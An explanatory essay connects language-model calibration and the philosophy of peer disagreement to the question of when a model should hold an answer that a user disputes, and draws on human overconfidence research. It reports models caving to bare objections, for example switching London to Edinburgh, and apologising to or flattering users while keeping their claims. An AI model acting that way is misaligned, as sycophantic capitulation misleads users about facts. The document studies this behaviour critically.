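# Language model calibration and the case for holding firm when a user disagrees

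## Steadfast norms, calibration and how the two are connected

Users often dispute a language model's answers, and the model must then keep the answer, change it or withdraw it. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model abandoning a correct answer. A user asks for the capital of the UK, and the model answers London. When the user replies that this is completely false, the model apologises, agrees and says the capital is Edinburgh.

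A model should not abandon a correct answer when a user disagrees without giving a reason. A rule of never backing down would be no better, since models make mistakes and users catch them. Two bodies of research bear on when a model should hold firm. Philosophers have argued, mostly since the mid-2000s, about how far a person should revise a belief on learning that someone equally reliable disagrees. A steadfast norm permits the person to keep the belief, and one version does so only when the person's confidence is high and justified. Computer scientists have measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. A language model can apply the confidence-based norm only as well as its confidence tracks its accuracy, and researchers can measure this by testing its calibration.

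### What models do when users object

Alnasser and colleagues asked 14 models 210 questions, seeking facts, explanations and advice in seven fields such as health, law and history. They then objected to the answers with scripted lines, some gentle and some as blunt as "That's completely false", and collected 32,340 replies. The models kept their original claim in 65% of the replies, softened it in 18% and dropped it in 15%. They replaced it with a different claim in only 1.5%, so a switch like the one from London to Edinburgh is rare. In 85% of the replies the model validated the user by apologising, praising or agreeing in tone. Of the replies with an outright apology, 59% still kept the claim. For example, when a user doubted its date for the fall of the Berlin Wall, one model replied, "You are right! The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. My apologies for the error."

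Individual models differed widely from these averages. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while DeepSeek 7B, a small older model, did so in 40%. General ability does not explain the spread, since Claude Haiku 4.5, which Alnasser and colleagues place in their frontier group, kept its claims at least 24 percentage points less often than the average. The kind of objection also mattered, but it affected models differently. A flat factual correction made Claude Sonnet 4.6 keep its claim 23 points more often than usual and DeepSeek 7B 25 points less often.

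About 96% of the first answers to the factual questions were correct, so a model that never changed its answer would have done very well on them. This is partly because the script objected regardless of the answer, so an objection was no evidence that the answer was wrong. Real users are presumably more selective. Alnasser and colleagues also did not measure how confident the models were, so their figures do not show whether the models kept the claims they had most reason to keep.

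### Three norms for disagreement

Most of the philosophical work concerns epistemic peers. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, counts two people as peers on a question if they know the relevant evidence and arguments equally well and are equals in general intellectual virtues such as thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Under Elga's (2006) test, in *Reflection and Disagreement*, you count someone as a peer if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed. Elga's test suits language models better, because a model and its user rarely share the same evidence and have very different abilities. Worsnip (2014), in *Disagreement about Disagreement?*, makes the related point that you can greatly respect someone's intellect and still think their views on a topic are unreliable.

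Exact peers are rare, and Feldman and Warfield (2010), in *Disagreement*, call the notion an idealisation. A chatbot also usually has almost no information about the user. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such ignorance probably changes little, because someone with no good reason to think either party better placed to judge is in much the same position as someone facing a peer.

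A conciliatory norm requires an agent to move toward the view of a peer, someone it had reason to think equally reliable. In Elga's version, the equal weight view, your confidence that you are right should match the probability you would have given to being right in a disagreement of this kind, setting aside your reasoning on the disputed question. With a peer, that probability is 50%. If one peer gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and the other gives it 0.3, both should move to 0.5.

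In Elga's main argument, two friends judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. If one of them were entitled to be 70% sure of being right in each disagreement, that friend could conclude after enough races, just by counting disagreements, that the other was the worse judge. Elga finds this absurd, which seems right. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, states the norm as two principles. The first is that you should look for an explanation of the disagreement without relying on your own reasoning about the disputed matter. The second is that you should move toward your friend's view to the extent that a mistake by you explains the disagreement as well as a mistake by your friend.

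Kelly defended the right-reasons form of the steadfast norm, in which whether you may hold firm depends on who judged the evidence correctly. If the evidence supports your view and you saw that it did, you may keep the view when a peer rejects it, and the peer ought to change theirs. Kelly later gave up the argument for this position and accepted that disagreement itself carries some weight, although Titelbaum defended a version of the position in 2015. Under this norm, the model that answered London could have kept its answer, but the norm gives no guidance to a model that cannot tell its good judgments from its bad ones.

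The justificationist norm lies between these positions. Lackey (2008), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, argues that how much you must revise depends on how high your justified confidence was before the disagreement and on what you know about your own epistemic situation. Lackey has in mind personal information that you usually lack about the other person, such as the knowledge that you are not exhausted or suffering side effects from medication. Besong, in *Disagreeing with Confidence*, reads Lackey as requiring no revision in ordinary disagreements when you have both very high justified confidence and this kind of personal information. The norm doesn't support an agent that merely sounds sure, because, as Besong notes, confidence that exceeds someone's justification plausibly gives them no grounds for staying firm.

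The camps are closer in practice than their labels suggest. Worsnip observes that nearly everyone in the debate accepts that some disagreements call for revision and others call for little or none. They differ over what distinguishes these cases, but writers on every side treat confidence as relevant. Elga includes each party's confidence among the circumstances that a person should take into account. Christensen thinks that when people are highly confident, they typically have good reason to believe their reasoning was reliable. So a conciliatory model, like a steadfast one, would need a trustworthy confidence signal to conciliate by the right amount.

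### Calibration and discrimination

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence c, a share c of the answers that it gives with that confidence are correct:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

No finite set of answers can test this at every level, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, give the usual formula:

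ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here N is the total number of answers, nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, accₖ is the share of those answers that are correct, and confₖ is the bin's average confidence.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 for the first group and zero for the second. Each group contains half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

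The ECE in this example is only 0.10, but all of the error is in the high-confidence answers, where a norm based on confidence would permit the model to hold firm. A model that stood by every answer at 90% would stand by 30 wrong answers in 100, three times as many as its confidence implies. The ECE also ignores the direction of the error, so a model that defends wrong answers because it is overconfident can have the same ECE as one that gives up right answers because it is underconfident.

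Perfect calibration is not enough to tell a model which answers to defend. Its confidence must also separate right answers from wrong ones, a property called discrimination. A model that reports 75% confidence in every answer and is right 75% of the time has an ECE of zero but no discrimination, so its confidence can't show which answers to defend. With a cut-off of 70%, it defends every answer, including the quarter that are wrong, and with a cut-off of 80% it defends none.

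The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Chance would give a score of 0.5, and 1 is perfect. The model that always says 75% scores 0.5, because every pair is a tie. The model with the two groups of 100 does hardly better. It has 130 right answers and 70 wrong ones, which makes 9,100 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 2,800 of them and the two tie in 4,500, so the AUROC is (2,800 + 2,250) / 9,100, or about 0.55.

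A model can also discriminate well but be badly calibrated. If it gave 99% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one, its AUROC would be 1, and anyone who knew this could set the cut-off at 97% and have the model defend only right answers. Rescaling the confidence scores can fix this sort of miscalibration but not poor discrimination, because it leaves the answers in the same order.

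### Five signals of confidence

For a language model there is no single quantity that everyone agrees to call confidence. Five candidates recur in the experiments.

Stated confidence is whatever the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, in words or as a number.

Length-normalised token probability comes from the way the model produces text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. For an answer made of n tokens w₁ to wₙ, the confidence is:

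c = exp[ (1/n) × Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) ]

with each probability also depending on the question. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. An answer with two tokens at 0.9 and 0.4 gets 0.6. Without the division by n, long answers would look doubtful just for being long: ten tokens at 0.9 each multiply to 0.35. The number describes wording, however. A model that splits its probability between "London" and "It's London" will show a lower figure for each, although they are the same answer.

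Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022 to measure a model's confidence in its answers. The model is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true or false, and the probability it assigns to "True" is its confidence score.

One way to estimate a model's confidence without seeing its probabilities is to ask it the same question many times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and count how often it gives the same answer. If it answers "London" in eight of ten tries, its estimated confidence in that answer is 0.8.

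A probe is a small separate network that estimates how likely a language model's answer is to be right. It bases the estimate on the model's hidden states, the internal numbers the model computes while processing text. Zhang and colleagues built a two-layer probe and trained it without altering the language model. To train a probe, researchers need answers they have already checked for correctness.

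Anyone with a chatbot can ask for stated confidence or repeat a question. Token probabilities and P(True) require the model's output probabilities, which companies do not always provide, and a probe requires access to the model's internal activations. The signals can also differ greatly in how well calibrated they are. On first answers to questions from TriviaQA, a trivia test, Zhang and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B by token probability and 0.22 by stated confidence. For Qwen 2.5 7B, another small model from 2024, the figures were 0.24 and 0.44. Calling a model well calibrated therefore means little without specifying the signal and the questions.

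### From the norm to the signal

These measurements are relevant to a norm like Lackey's, which permits firmness when justified confidence is high. An agent can apply the norm only through some signal of that confidence, so the signal has to be reliable in the cases where the agent applies the norm.

Those cases form the disputed set, the answers users object to, which can differ greatly from the model's answers as a whole. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and users object to 5% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, users would object to 45 right ones and 50 wrong ones, so the model's accuracy on the disputed set would be 47%. A signal of 90% for every answer would be perfectly calibrated over all 1,000 answers but 43 points too high on the disputed ones.

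The same arithmetic shows why holding firm is attractive when confidence is high. These users are ten times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one, so an objection divides the odds of being right by ten. For an answer with a 90% chance of being right, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 0.9 to 1, the same 47% as before. For an answer with a 99.9% chance, they fall from 999 to 1 to about 100 to 1, or 99%, so holding firm seems correct in the London example.

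But suppose the signal reads 99.9% for answers that are right 90% of the time. After an objection, the model should be 47% confident in its answer, but if it trusts the signal, it will act as though it were 99% confident. The objection has increased the error from about ten points to about fifty.

A defender of the right-reasons view would reject the step about signals, since on that view a model that judged the evidence correctly may stay firm even without a sign that it did. The signal also need not be perfect. Worsnip separates an estimate of someone's reliability from how well supported that estimate is, since it may rest on a long track record or on almost nothing. By that standard, a rough signal that researchers have checked against thousands of disputed answers could justify firmness better than a precise-looking one that nobody has checked.

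The serious threat to the norm is a confidence signal that tracks something other than correctness. A model's confidence might be high because an answer reads smoothly or because the model gives the same answer every time, and wrong answers can have both properties. A model that followed the norm would then hold firmest on its most fluent and most stable mistakes. Even so, giving way would not necessarily be safer, because a model that yields to every objection will end up abandoning correct answers, for example by telling a user that the capital of the UK is Edinburgh.

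## The restaurant bill and the argument for holding firm when confidence is high

Much of the philosophical case for holding firm rests on stories about friends splitting a restaurant bill. Christensen introduced two of them in 2007, and later writers have reworked both.

In the ordinary case, you and a friend agree to add a 20% tip, split the total and round up to the nearest dollar. You each do the sum in your head, and you get $43 while your friend gets $45. You have done this many times, and when your answers differed, a calculator showed each of you to be right equally often. Neither of you is tired, and neither has had more wine than the other. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, notes that even opponents of conciliatory norms usually grant that you should become much less confident in $43, and should not be significantly more confident in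 it than in $45.

*Rational Humility and Other Epistemic Killjoys* (Vavova, 2010) discusses an extreme version of the case, in which your friend's answer is different. You calculate that each share is $19, and your friend calculates $230. If you are right, the whole bill with the tip is about $38, so your friend's figure for one share is six times the entire bill. Vavova assumes everyone agrees that you need not change your view at all.

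The obvious difference is what could have produced each answer. People often slip in mental arithmetic, a slip can easily change the answer by $2, and you can't tell which of you made it. But a slip hardly ever produces a share larger than the whole bill, so your friend is more likely to be joking, and you know that you aren't.

Neither case shows that confidence matters, since your method is the same in both. In a third case, which Christensen adapts from Lackey and others, the answers are still $43 and $45, but your confidence is different. You work the sum out on paper, check it, and redo it in several ways on a well-tested calculator. You feel alert throughout and get $43 every time. Your friend, who seems to have been just as careful, announces $45. Many people feel that you should hardly lower your confidence, and Christensen largely shares the feeling.

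These verdicts are intuitions about invented stories. According to a University of Pittsburgh account of a talk on this literature, such stories lead the reader to the intended view. Philosophers' explanations for the verdicts therefore matter more than the verdicts themselves, because only an explanation can apply to an agent unlike the people in the stories.

### Lackey's explanation

Lackey's justificationist norm covers all three cases, and one of Lackey's own examples shows how to apply it. You have lived in Chicago for fifteen years and often eat at My Thai, on Michigan Avenue. Your neighbour moved into the building the same weekend as you, knows the city as well as you do and also eats there. One day your neighbour tells you that My Thai is on State Street.

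Before this conversation you would have thought your neighbour as reliable about the city as you are. But years of visits very strongly support your belief about the restaurant, so your high confidence is justified. You also know that you are thinking clearly, and you can't know this nearly as well about your neighbour. Lackey calls this difference in personal information a symmetry breaker. Because your belief is so well supported, it is more reasonable to suppose that something is wrong with your neighbour's thinking or evidence than with yours. You may then stop treating your neighbour as a peer on this question, and you need not give the disagreement the weight you would give a peer's.

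You have the same personal information in the ordinary restaurant case, but there it doesn't justify holding firm. Lackey's explanation is that a single mental calculation justifies only moderate confidence. The symmetry between you and the other diner therefore remains, and you have to revise your belief substantially.

Lackey's most extreme example is elementary arithmetic. If a friend sincerely insisted that 2 + 2 = 5, you would surely conclude that something was wrong with the friend, although you had no reason to think so beforehand. Lackey thinks cases like this refute Independence, Christensen's rule against relying on your own reasoning about the disputed matter. You seem to break that rule here, because your only reason for trusting your friend less is that the answer is 4.

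Lackey (2010), in *What should we do when we disagree?*, adds two problems for rival views. The "one against many" problem applies to strict steadfast views, such as Kelly's early claim that disagreement is no good reason to change one's original view. If your own reasoning entitles you to dismiss one peer, it seems to entitle you to dismiss a hundred, yet enough independent dissenters ought to sway you. The "many against one" problem applies to strict conciliatory views. If one peer's dissent is enough to make you suspend judgment, it does so even when nine other peers agree with you.

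The justificationist norm can account for both. Agreement from nine peers raises your justified confidence, so the one dissenter matters less. Several dissenters are hard to explain away as malfunctioning. If three people each have an independent 1 in 100 chance of being drunk or joking, the chance that all three are is one in a million.

The second problem, however, affects only the crudest conciliatory views. Wang's *The Total Evidence View as a Case for Conciliationism* quotes Kelly's description of an equal weight view that averages all the peers' opinions. On this view, if you and nine others give a claim a probability of 0.9 and one person gives it 0.1, the average is 0.83, so the dissenter has little effect. Vavova also thinks Lackey is wrong to say that Elga and Christensen think every peer disagreement calls for the same response.

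### The conciliationist reply

Christensen accepts most of Lackey's analysis but draws the opposite conclusion about Independence. The principle is meant to block a bad argument: "I believe this claim, the claim is true, so anyone who denies it is wrong and I can ignore them." A beginner could use that to dismiss every expert in a field. In *Disagreement and Deep Disagreement*, Barker compares this argument to a puzzle that Gilbert Harman credits to Saul Kripke. If you know something is true, you know that any evidence against it is misleading, so you could apparently ignore all such evidence from then on.

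According to Christensen, you can hold firm after careful checking without arguing this way. You can reason that you used an extremely reliable method, and that two people who both used such methods would almost never sincerely report different answers. Since you did report different answers, one of you probably misapplied the method or is insincere. You can rule out most of the ways this could be true of you. You know, for instance, that you aren't lying for fun and didn't just go through the motions of checking, but you don't know this about your friend.

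This argument doesn't rely on the $43 figure, and you could have written it down before the bill arrived, which is why Christensen thinks it respects Independence. It also applies when a friend says that 2 + 2 = 5, since the friend is far more likely to be teasing you than to believe it.

An opponent can reply that you have the same personal information in the ordinary case, where it gives you almost no reason to hold firm, so your confidence in $43 must be what justifies holding firm here. Christensen answers that the reliability of the method is what matters, and high confidence merely accompanies it. A reliable method makes everyday slips very unlikely, which leaves only strange explanations of the disagreement, and personal information is good for ruling those out even though it is useless for ruling out slips.

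Some invented numbers make this clearer. Let s be the chance that a given person makes an undetected slip. Let f be the chance that your friend is joking, drunk or otherwise not giving a competent answer, and let m be the chance that something comparable is wrong with you and you haven't noticed. If these chances are small and exactly one of you is right, the probability that it is you is about:

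(s + f) / (2s + f + m)

The numerator is your friend's total chance of error, and the denominator adds yours to it. Suppose f is 1 in 1,000 and your personal information reduces m to zero.

| Chance of a slip (s) | Confidence before | Confidence after | Odds before | Odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 95% | about 50% | 19 to 1 | about 1 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 67% | 999 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
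| 1 in 100,000 | 99.999% | 99% | about 100,000 to 1 | about 100 to 1 |

The top row resembles the ordinary restaurant case and the bottom row resembles the careful one. Your personal information is equally good in both, but it makes a difference of half a percentage point in the ordinary case and nearly fifty in the careful one.

The result also depends heavily on m. In the bottom row, if m is a tenth of f instead of zero, your confidence after the disagreement is 90%. If m equals f, it is 50% however careful you were. Another of Christensen's examples shows how m could be large. You take part in a trial of a drug that ruins people's algebra without their noticing, and half of the pills are placebos. On tapes of earlier sessions, you see yourself heatedly defending obvious mistakes. Feeling clear-headed after you take a pill is therefore no evidence that your algebra is sound.

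Wang goes further and includes this point in the norm, so that a disagreement requires you to suspend judgment only if you are justified in thinking that neither belief comes from a performance error or a compromised mental state. Taken literally, this exempts too many disagreements, because in the ordinary restaurant case at least one of the friends must have made an error. The condition has to concern errors that you have some reason to attribute to one particular person.

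Christensen and Lackey agree about what you should do in the restaurant cases, but they disagree about what you need to know to justify it. Lackey counts high justified confidence as part of the grounds for holding firm, while Christensen bases firmness on facts about your method and treats confidence as at best a sign of those facts. The difference matters in practice whenever confidence doesn't match reliability, which often happens in people. Christensen's version is safer for an agent whose confidence nobody has checked, because it focuses on error rates.

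Other philosophers deny that you need independent grounds. Barker reconstructs an argument from David Enoch and Karl Schafer that you are entitled to trust your own faculties until you have evidence against them. On this argument, you may therefore count a disagreement as evidence against the other person. Schafer imagines two exam papers with 100 yes-or-no answers each. Each answer on the first has a 95% chance of being right. You know nothing about the second except that it differs from the first in five places. It makes sense to mark the second paper by the first, which gives each of those five answers a 5% chance of being right and the whole paper an expected score of 90.5%.

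Barker thinks the example works only because one person is exceptional and the other is an unknown. A doctor treating an emergency on a train can ignore a random passenger's diagnosis, but a peer is by definition someone you have reason to think competent. A chatbot talking to an anonymous user can claim the doctor's position only if it has the equivalent of the 95% record, and being entitled to trust itself doesn't give it one.

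### Whether high confidence makes disagreement matter more

Vavova uses two more restaurant cases to argue that the link between confidence and firmness is wrong in principle. In the first, you are bad at percentages and calculating tips makes you nervous, so you have little confidence in your answer of $19. Your friend says $230. You can still dismiss that answer, even if your friend is normally better at maths than you are. So you don't need high confidence in your own answer to hold firm.

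In the second case, you and your friend both rarely make mistakes in mental arithmetic. You get $19 and your friend gets $23. Your initial confidence was high and justified, but so was your friend's, so it seems wrong to stay as confident. High, justified confidence is therefore not enough reason to hold firm either.

Lackey partly answers the nervous diner by allowing for "protected" beliefs, which are weaker beliefs shielded by a well-supported one. You may be unsure that your share is $19 but very sure that no share can exceed the bill. Vavova considers a similar repair, in which you need high confidence only that the other answer is false, and finds it more promising but incomplete. In Vavova's view, you can hold firm mostly because of your expectations about what kinds of disagreement are likely. You wouldn't expect friends who are trying to add up a bill to sincerely differ by $211.

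Vavova's positive argument starts from an urn of 100 marbles. If you are reasonably confident all of them are white, drawing a black one should shock you and make you abandon your belief. If you think 97 are white, a black marble should lower your confidence slightly, and if you think half are white, it should hardly matter. Disagreement works similarly. When the evidence on a question is clear, you should be confident and expect your peers to agree with you, so a dissenting peer is surprising and suggests that the evidence was less clear than you thought. On a hard question, such as whether the death penalty deters crime, you should expect dissent and should already have lowered your confidence, so meeting a dissenter tells you nothing new.

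Going by the table, Lackey and Vavova each seem to be right about a different quantity, so their claims may be compatible. The disagreement divides your odds of being right by about 19 in the top row, 500 in the middle row and 1,000 in the bottom row, so it is stronger evidence against you when you were more confident, as Vavova maintains. You still end up more confident in the lower rows, as Lackey's norm requires. The middle row also fits Vavova's example of two superb calculators. Each makes one mistake in a thousand sums, and each should drop from near certainty to about 67% confidence. At that level, you can still favour your own answer, but you are far too unsure to insist on it.

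You can't tell who is wrong from surprise alone, though Vavova agrees that a shocking answer like $230 can be evidence of a joke. Disagreement about something obvious needs an unusual explanation, and an agent may hold firm only if it has reason to think that explanation applies to the other person.

Christensen warns that being justified in holding firm about 2 + 2 does not justify holding firm about politics or philosophy, where honest disagreement is common. People virtually never disagree about beliefs that deserve extreme confidence, which is partly why it is so hard to believe that a sane and sincere friend would.

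### The charge of dogmatism

Besong criticizes the other half of Lackey's norm, which concerns personal information. As Lackey concedes, you nearly always know more about your own state than about anyone else's. If this advantage and high justified confidence are enough to justify holding firm, then almost no disagreement can require you to revise a very well-supported belief.

Besong's main example adapts an old philosophical case. Keith sees a man hide a library book under his coat and recognises him as Tom Grabit, a student he has often taught. When Keith calls out Tom's name, the thief runs. Keith's colleague Terence, who also teaches Tom, says that Tom wasn't there. Tom had told Terence that he would be at a conference thousands of miles away, and Terence has also heard that Tom has an identical twin. Under Lackey's norm, Keith may stay just as sure that the thief was Tom, because his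 confidence was high and justified and he knows more about his own state of mind than about Terence's. But it would be dogmatic not to wonder whether he saw the twin.

A defender of Lackey could say that Terence is no longer a peer, because he has better evidence. Besong replies that their evidence is about equally good, since a clear view of a familiar face counts for roughly as much as a remembered travel plan. The defender could instead limit the norm to disagreements where the other person offers no new evidence. Besong thinks this limit is arbitrary for Lackey, because her account is meant for everyday disputes between people with different background knowledge.

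Besong then tries an amendment that removes the immunity whenever the other person's evidence would undermine your belief if it were true. This gives the right verdict in the twin case but not in the bill case. Suppose your calculator shows $12 and your friend Joe reports that his shows $15. If Joe did the sum correctly, you are wrong, so the amended norm would require you to suspend judgment, even though Lackey and most others think you may hold firm. A norm therefore has to give some weight to what the other person reports without treating it as established fact.

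On the surviving version, you may hold firm when you are highly confident, your personal information favours you, and the most rational response is to think the other person is mistaken. Besong finds this plausible but incomplete, because it includes no rule for weighing a person's evidence against doubts about that person. Besong acknowledges in a note that Lackey may hold this weaker view.

The objection succeeds against any norm that lets a confident speaker ignore new information. It is much weaker against holding firm when someone merely denies a claim. Terence is persuasive because he mentions a twin. If he had said only "No, it wasn't Tom", Keith could reasonably have stayed fairly sure. A user who tells a chatbot that its answer is completely false is offering the same kind of bare denial, but one who says that the law changed last year has given it something to check.

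### Conditions for holding firm

Lackey and Christensen disagree about why holding firm is permissible, but their accounts and Besong's correction together imply a set of requirements for doing so. An experimenter could test each requirement on a person or a machine.

1. The agent's high-confidence answers are almost never wrong. Against an equally reliable person, being right 95% of the time is not nearly enough, as the top row of the table shows. The test is the error rate on answers of the same kind, measured separately for the answers that people dispute.

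2. Its confidence depends on how reliable its method was. An experimenter can make the agent rush some answers and check others, then see whether confidence rises only where accuracy does.

3. The agent can tell when it is malfunctioning, and can tell this better about itself than about the person who disagrees. Christensen's drug trial suggests a test: impair the agent without informing it and see whether it notices. It is an open question whether a language model has personal information of this sort.

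4. People who contradict its high-confidence answers are usually wrong. This requires a record of real objections and someone to check them.

5. The agent responds to new evidence even when its confidence is high. The same objection can be put to it twice, once as a bare denial and once with a relevant fact such as the existence of a twin. Confidence should fall clearly further the second time, and by an amount that depends on how credible the source is.

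6. Its firmness weakens as independent dissenters accumulate. Ten people who each worked out the answer should move it much more than one person who repeats the same objection ten times.

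## Human overconfidence and whether steadfast norms survive it

Psychologists have long tested whether people meet the first of these conditions, that high-confidence answers are almost never wrong. In the best-known test, which Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported in *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), participants fell far short of it.

### Certainty at a million to one

In the first experiment, people answered general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. They also gave the probability that each answer was right, in one version on a scale from 50% (a guess) to 100%. When they said 100%, they were right only about 70% to 85% of the time.

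Some people find probabilities confusing, so Fischhoff and colleagues next asked for odds. Participants saw more than 100 pairs of causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning, and picked the one that killed more Americans. Their accuracy matched their odds up to about 3 to 1, then barely rose as the odds increased. At 100 to 1, which implies 99% accuracy, they were right 73% of the time. At odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right 85% to 90% of the time. Even after a twenty-minute lecture on odds and probabilities, another group still gave odds of 1,000 to 1 when about 5 to 1 would have been accurate.

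The researchers then offered people bets on the answers to which they had given odds of 50 to 1 or better. Of 42 people, 39 were willing to play, although they would have lost more than $140 in total. When another group could play for real, 13 of 19 accepted, and the researchers waived their losses. At odds of 50 to 1, about 2% of answers should be wrong, but 12% were.

The argument for holding firm fails when errors are this large. Suppose you put the odds that your answer is right at a million to one, and an equally reliable person gives the opposite answer. Assume, as in the restaurant table, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the other person is joking or drunk and no chance that you are. If your odds were accurate, you could stay 99.9% sure. If you and the other person are actually right 90% of the time on such answers, you should be about 50% sure.

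### Hard questions and trick questions

Later researchers disputed how much of this overconfidence comes from people and how much from the questions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found overconfidence on sets of questions that people got less than about 75% right, and underconfidence on easier sets, as Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) recount in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*. This pattern, called the hard-easy effect, is partly arithmetic. On a scale from 50% to 100%, someone who gets half the answers right can't be underconfident, and someone who gets them all right can't be overconfident. In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle (2009) derived the conditions for the effect mathematically and concluded that nearly every kind of judge would show it.

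A more radical objection came from Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*. When people don't know which of two German cities is larger, they use cues, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. In West Germany in the late 1980s, where one city had such a team and the other didn't, the one with the team was larger 91% of the time. Someone who relied on this cue and felt 91% sure would be perfectly calibrated over all such pairs. But people who write quizzes like surprises. Asked whether New York or Rome is farther north, almost everyone gets it wrong, because the usual cues mislead. (It is Rome.)

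To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students 50 ordinary quiz questions and 300 questions about pairs of cities drawn at random from the larger ones in West Germany. The students were overconfident on the quiz, where their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 13.8 percentage points, but not on the city questions, where it fell 0.9 points short.

The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected that the city questions were easier. To test this, Juslin and colleagues collected results from 95 groups who had answered hand-picked questions and 35 who had answered randomly sampled ones. Overconfidence averaged 9 points on the hand-picked questions and 1 point on the randomly sampled ones. Among hard sets of equal difficulty, the averages were 10 points and 5 points. So difficulty explains some of the gap, but hand-picking also matters.

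The near-zero average overconfidence on the random city questions supports human judgment in general more than it supports the steadfast norm. The average can be near zero even when people are far too confident in their surest answers. The students were right only 90.8% of the time when they were 100% sure, but underconfidence at the low end of the scale offset this. Disputed questions are also unlikely to be a random sample. People seldom argue about a question when the usual cues lead everyone to the right answer, so real disputes probably resemble the quiz questions more than the city questions.

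Juslin and colleagues attribute much of the gap between confidence and accuracy at the top of the scale to noise in how people use it, since someone who is 95% sure may carelessly mark 100%. If so, people's stated numbers are less well calibrated than their underlying confidence, which is what they act on when they hold firm. The bets that people accepted in 1977 are some evidence against this explanation, though the researchers chose which answers to offer bets on based on the odds people had stated.

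The word "overconfidence" also covers different mistakes. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), separate three:

- overestimation, which is thinking you did better than you did;
- overplacement, which is wrongly thinking you did better than other people;
- overprecision, which is being too sure that your belief is accurate.

They point out that questions like the one about absinthe can't distinguish overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure of an answer is both an overestimate of your performance and an excess of certainty. Questions with numerical answers reveal overprecision more clearly. Soll, Palley and colleagues report in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that when people give ranges they are 90% sure contain the truth, the truth falls inside as little as 50% of the time.

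On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others, which is overplacement. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know their own scores imperfectly and other people's even less well. Suppose you expect to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it turns out to be very easy and you score 9. You have a rough sense that it went well, so you might guess that you scored 8. You know less about how others did, so your guess for them stays closer to 5, perhaps at 7, and you conclude that you beat them.

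Overplacement is the kind of overconfidence that leads people to dismiss a peer who disagrees. It is most common on easy tasks, where holding firm looks most attractive. On hard tasks, people may defer too readily to others even though they are too sure of their own answers. In one study that Moore and Healy cite, people gave themselves on average a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz about the native plants of the Amazon.

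### What it costs to keep your own estimate

Overconfidence matters here if it keeps people from giving way when they should. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion, which the researchers call egocentric discounting. They also found that an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, measured how much accuracy people lose through the habit. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw another student's estimate, picked at random from an earlier study, and could revise their own. They earned a small bonus for accuracy. This is close to the peer disagreement that philosophers discuss, because the advisers were similar students who were about as accurate and gave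 no reasons.

Yaniv measured the weight of advice as the share of the distance that a person moved toward it:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means holding firm, and 0.5 means splitting the difference, which is the equal weight view's rule for peers. The students' average weight was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than 0.5. Using the true dates, Yaniv calculated that the best weight would have averaged 0.44, which is close to an even split.

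The students' first estimates were wrong by 56.2 years on average and their final ones by 44.8, a 20% reduction in error that they would have lost by ignoring their peers' advice. Adding the missing 0.17 to the weight they gave the advice would have reduced their remaining error by only another 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Favouring their own estimates somewhat therefore hurt their accuracy much less than ignoring the advice would have.

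Favouring one's own view does more harm when several people disagree. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) call the losses from doing so "considerable", and report that people give others' opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight. This violates the sixth condition, that firmness should weaken as more independent people disagree.

Some of Yaniv's results favour the steadfast side. In a second study, the better-informed half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.33 when it was close to their own estimate and 0.17 when it was far away. The less informed half gave even distant advice a weight of 0.49. Advice reduced the first group's errors by 6% and the second group's by 27%, so the students who held firmest had the least to gain from moving. But Yaniv sorted the students by accuracy, not by how confident they felt.

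When people have their own estimate and another person's, they mostly either choose one or average the two. Soll and Larrick (2009) compared these strategies and found that averaging was more effective. In their model, how well each strategy works depends on the chance of identifying the better judge, how much more accurate that judge is, and how much the two judges' information overlaps.

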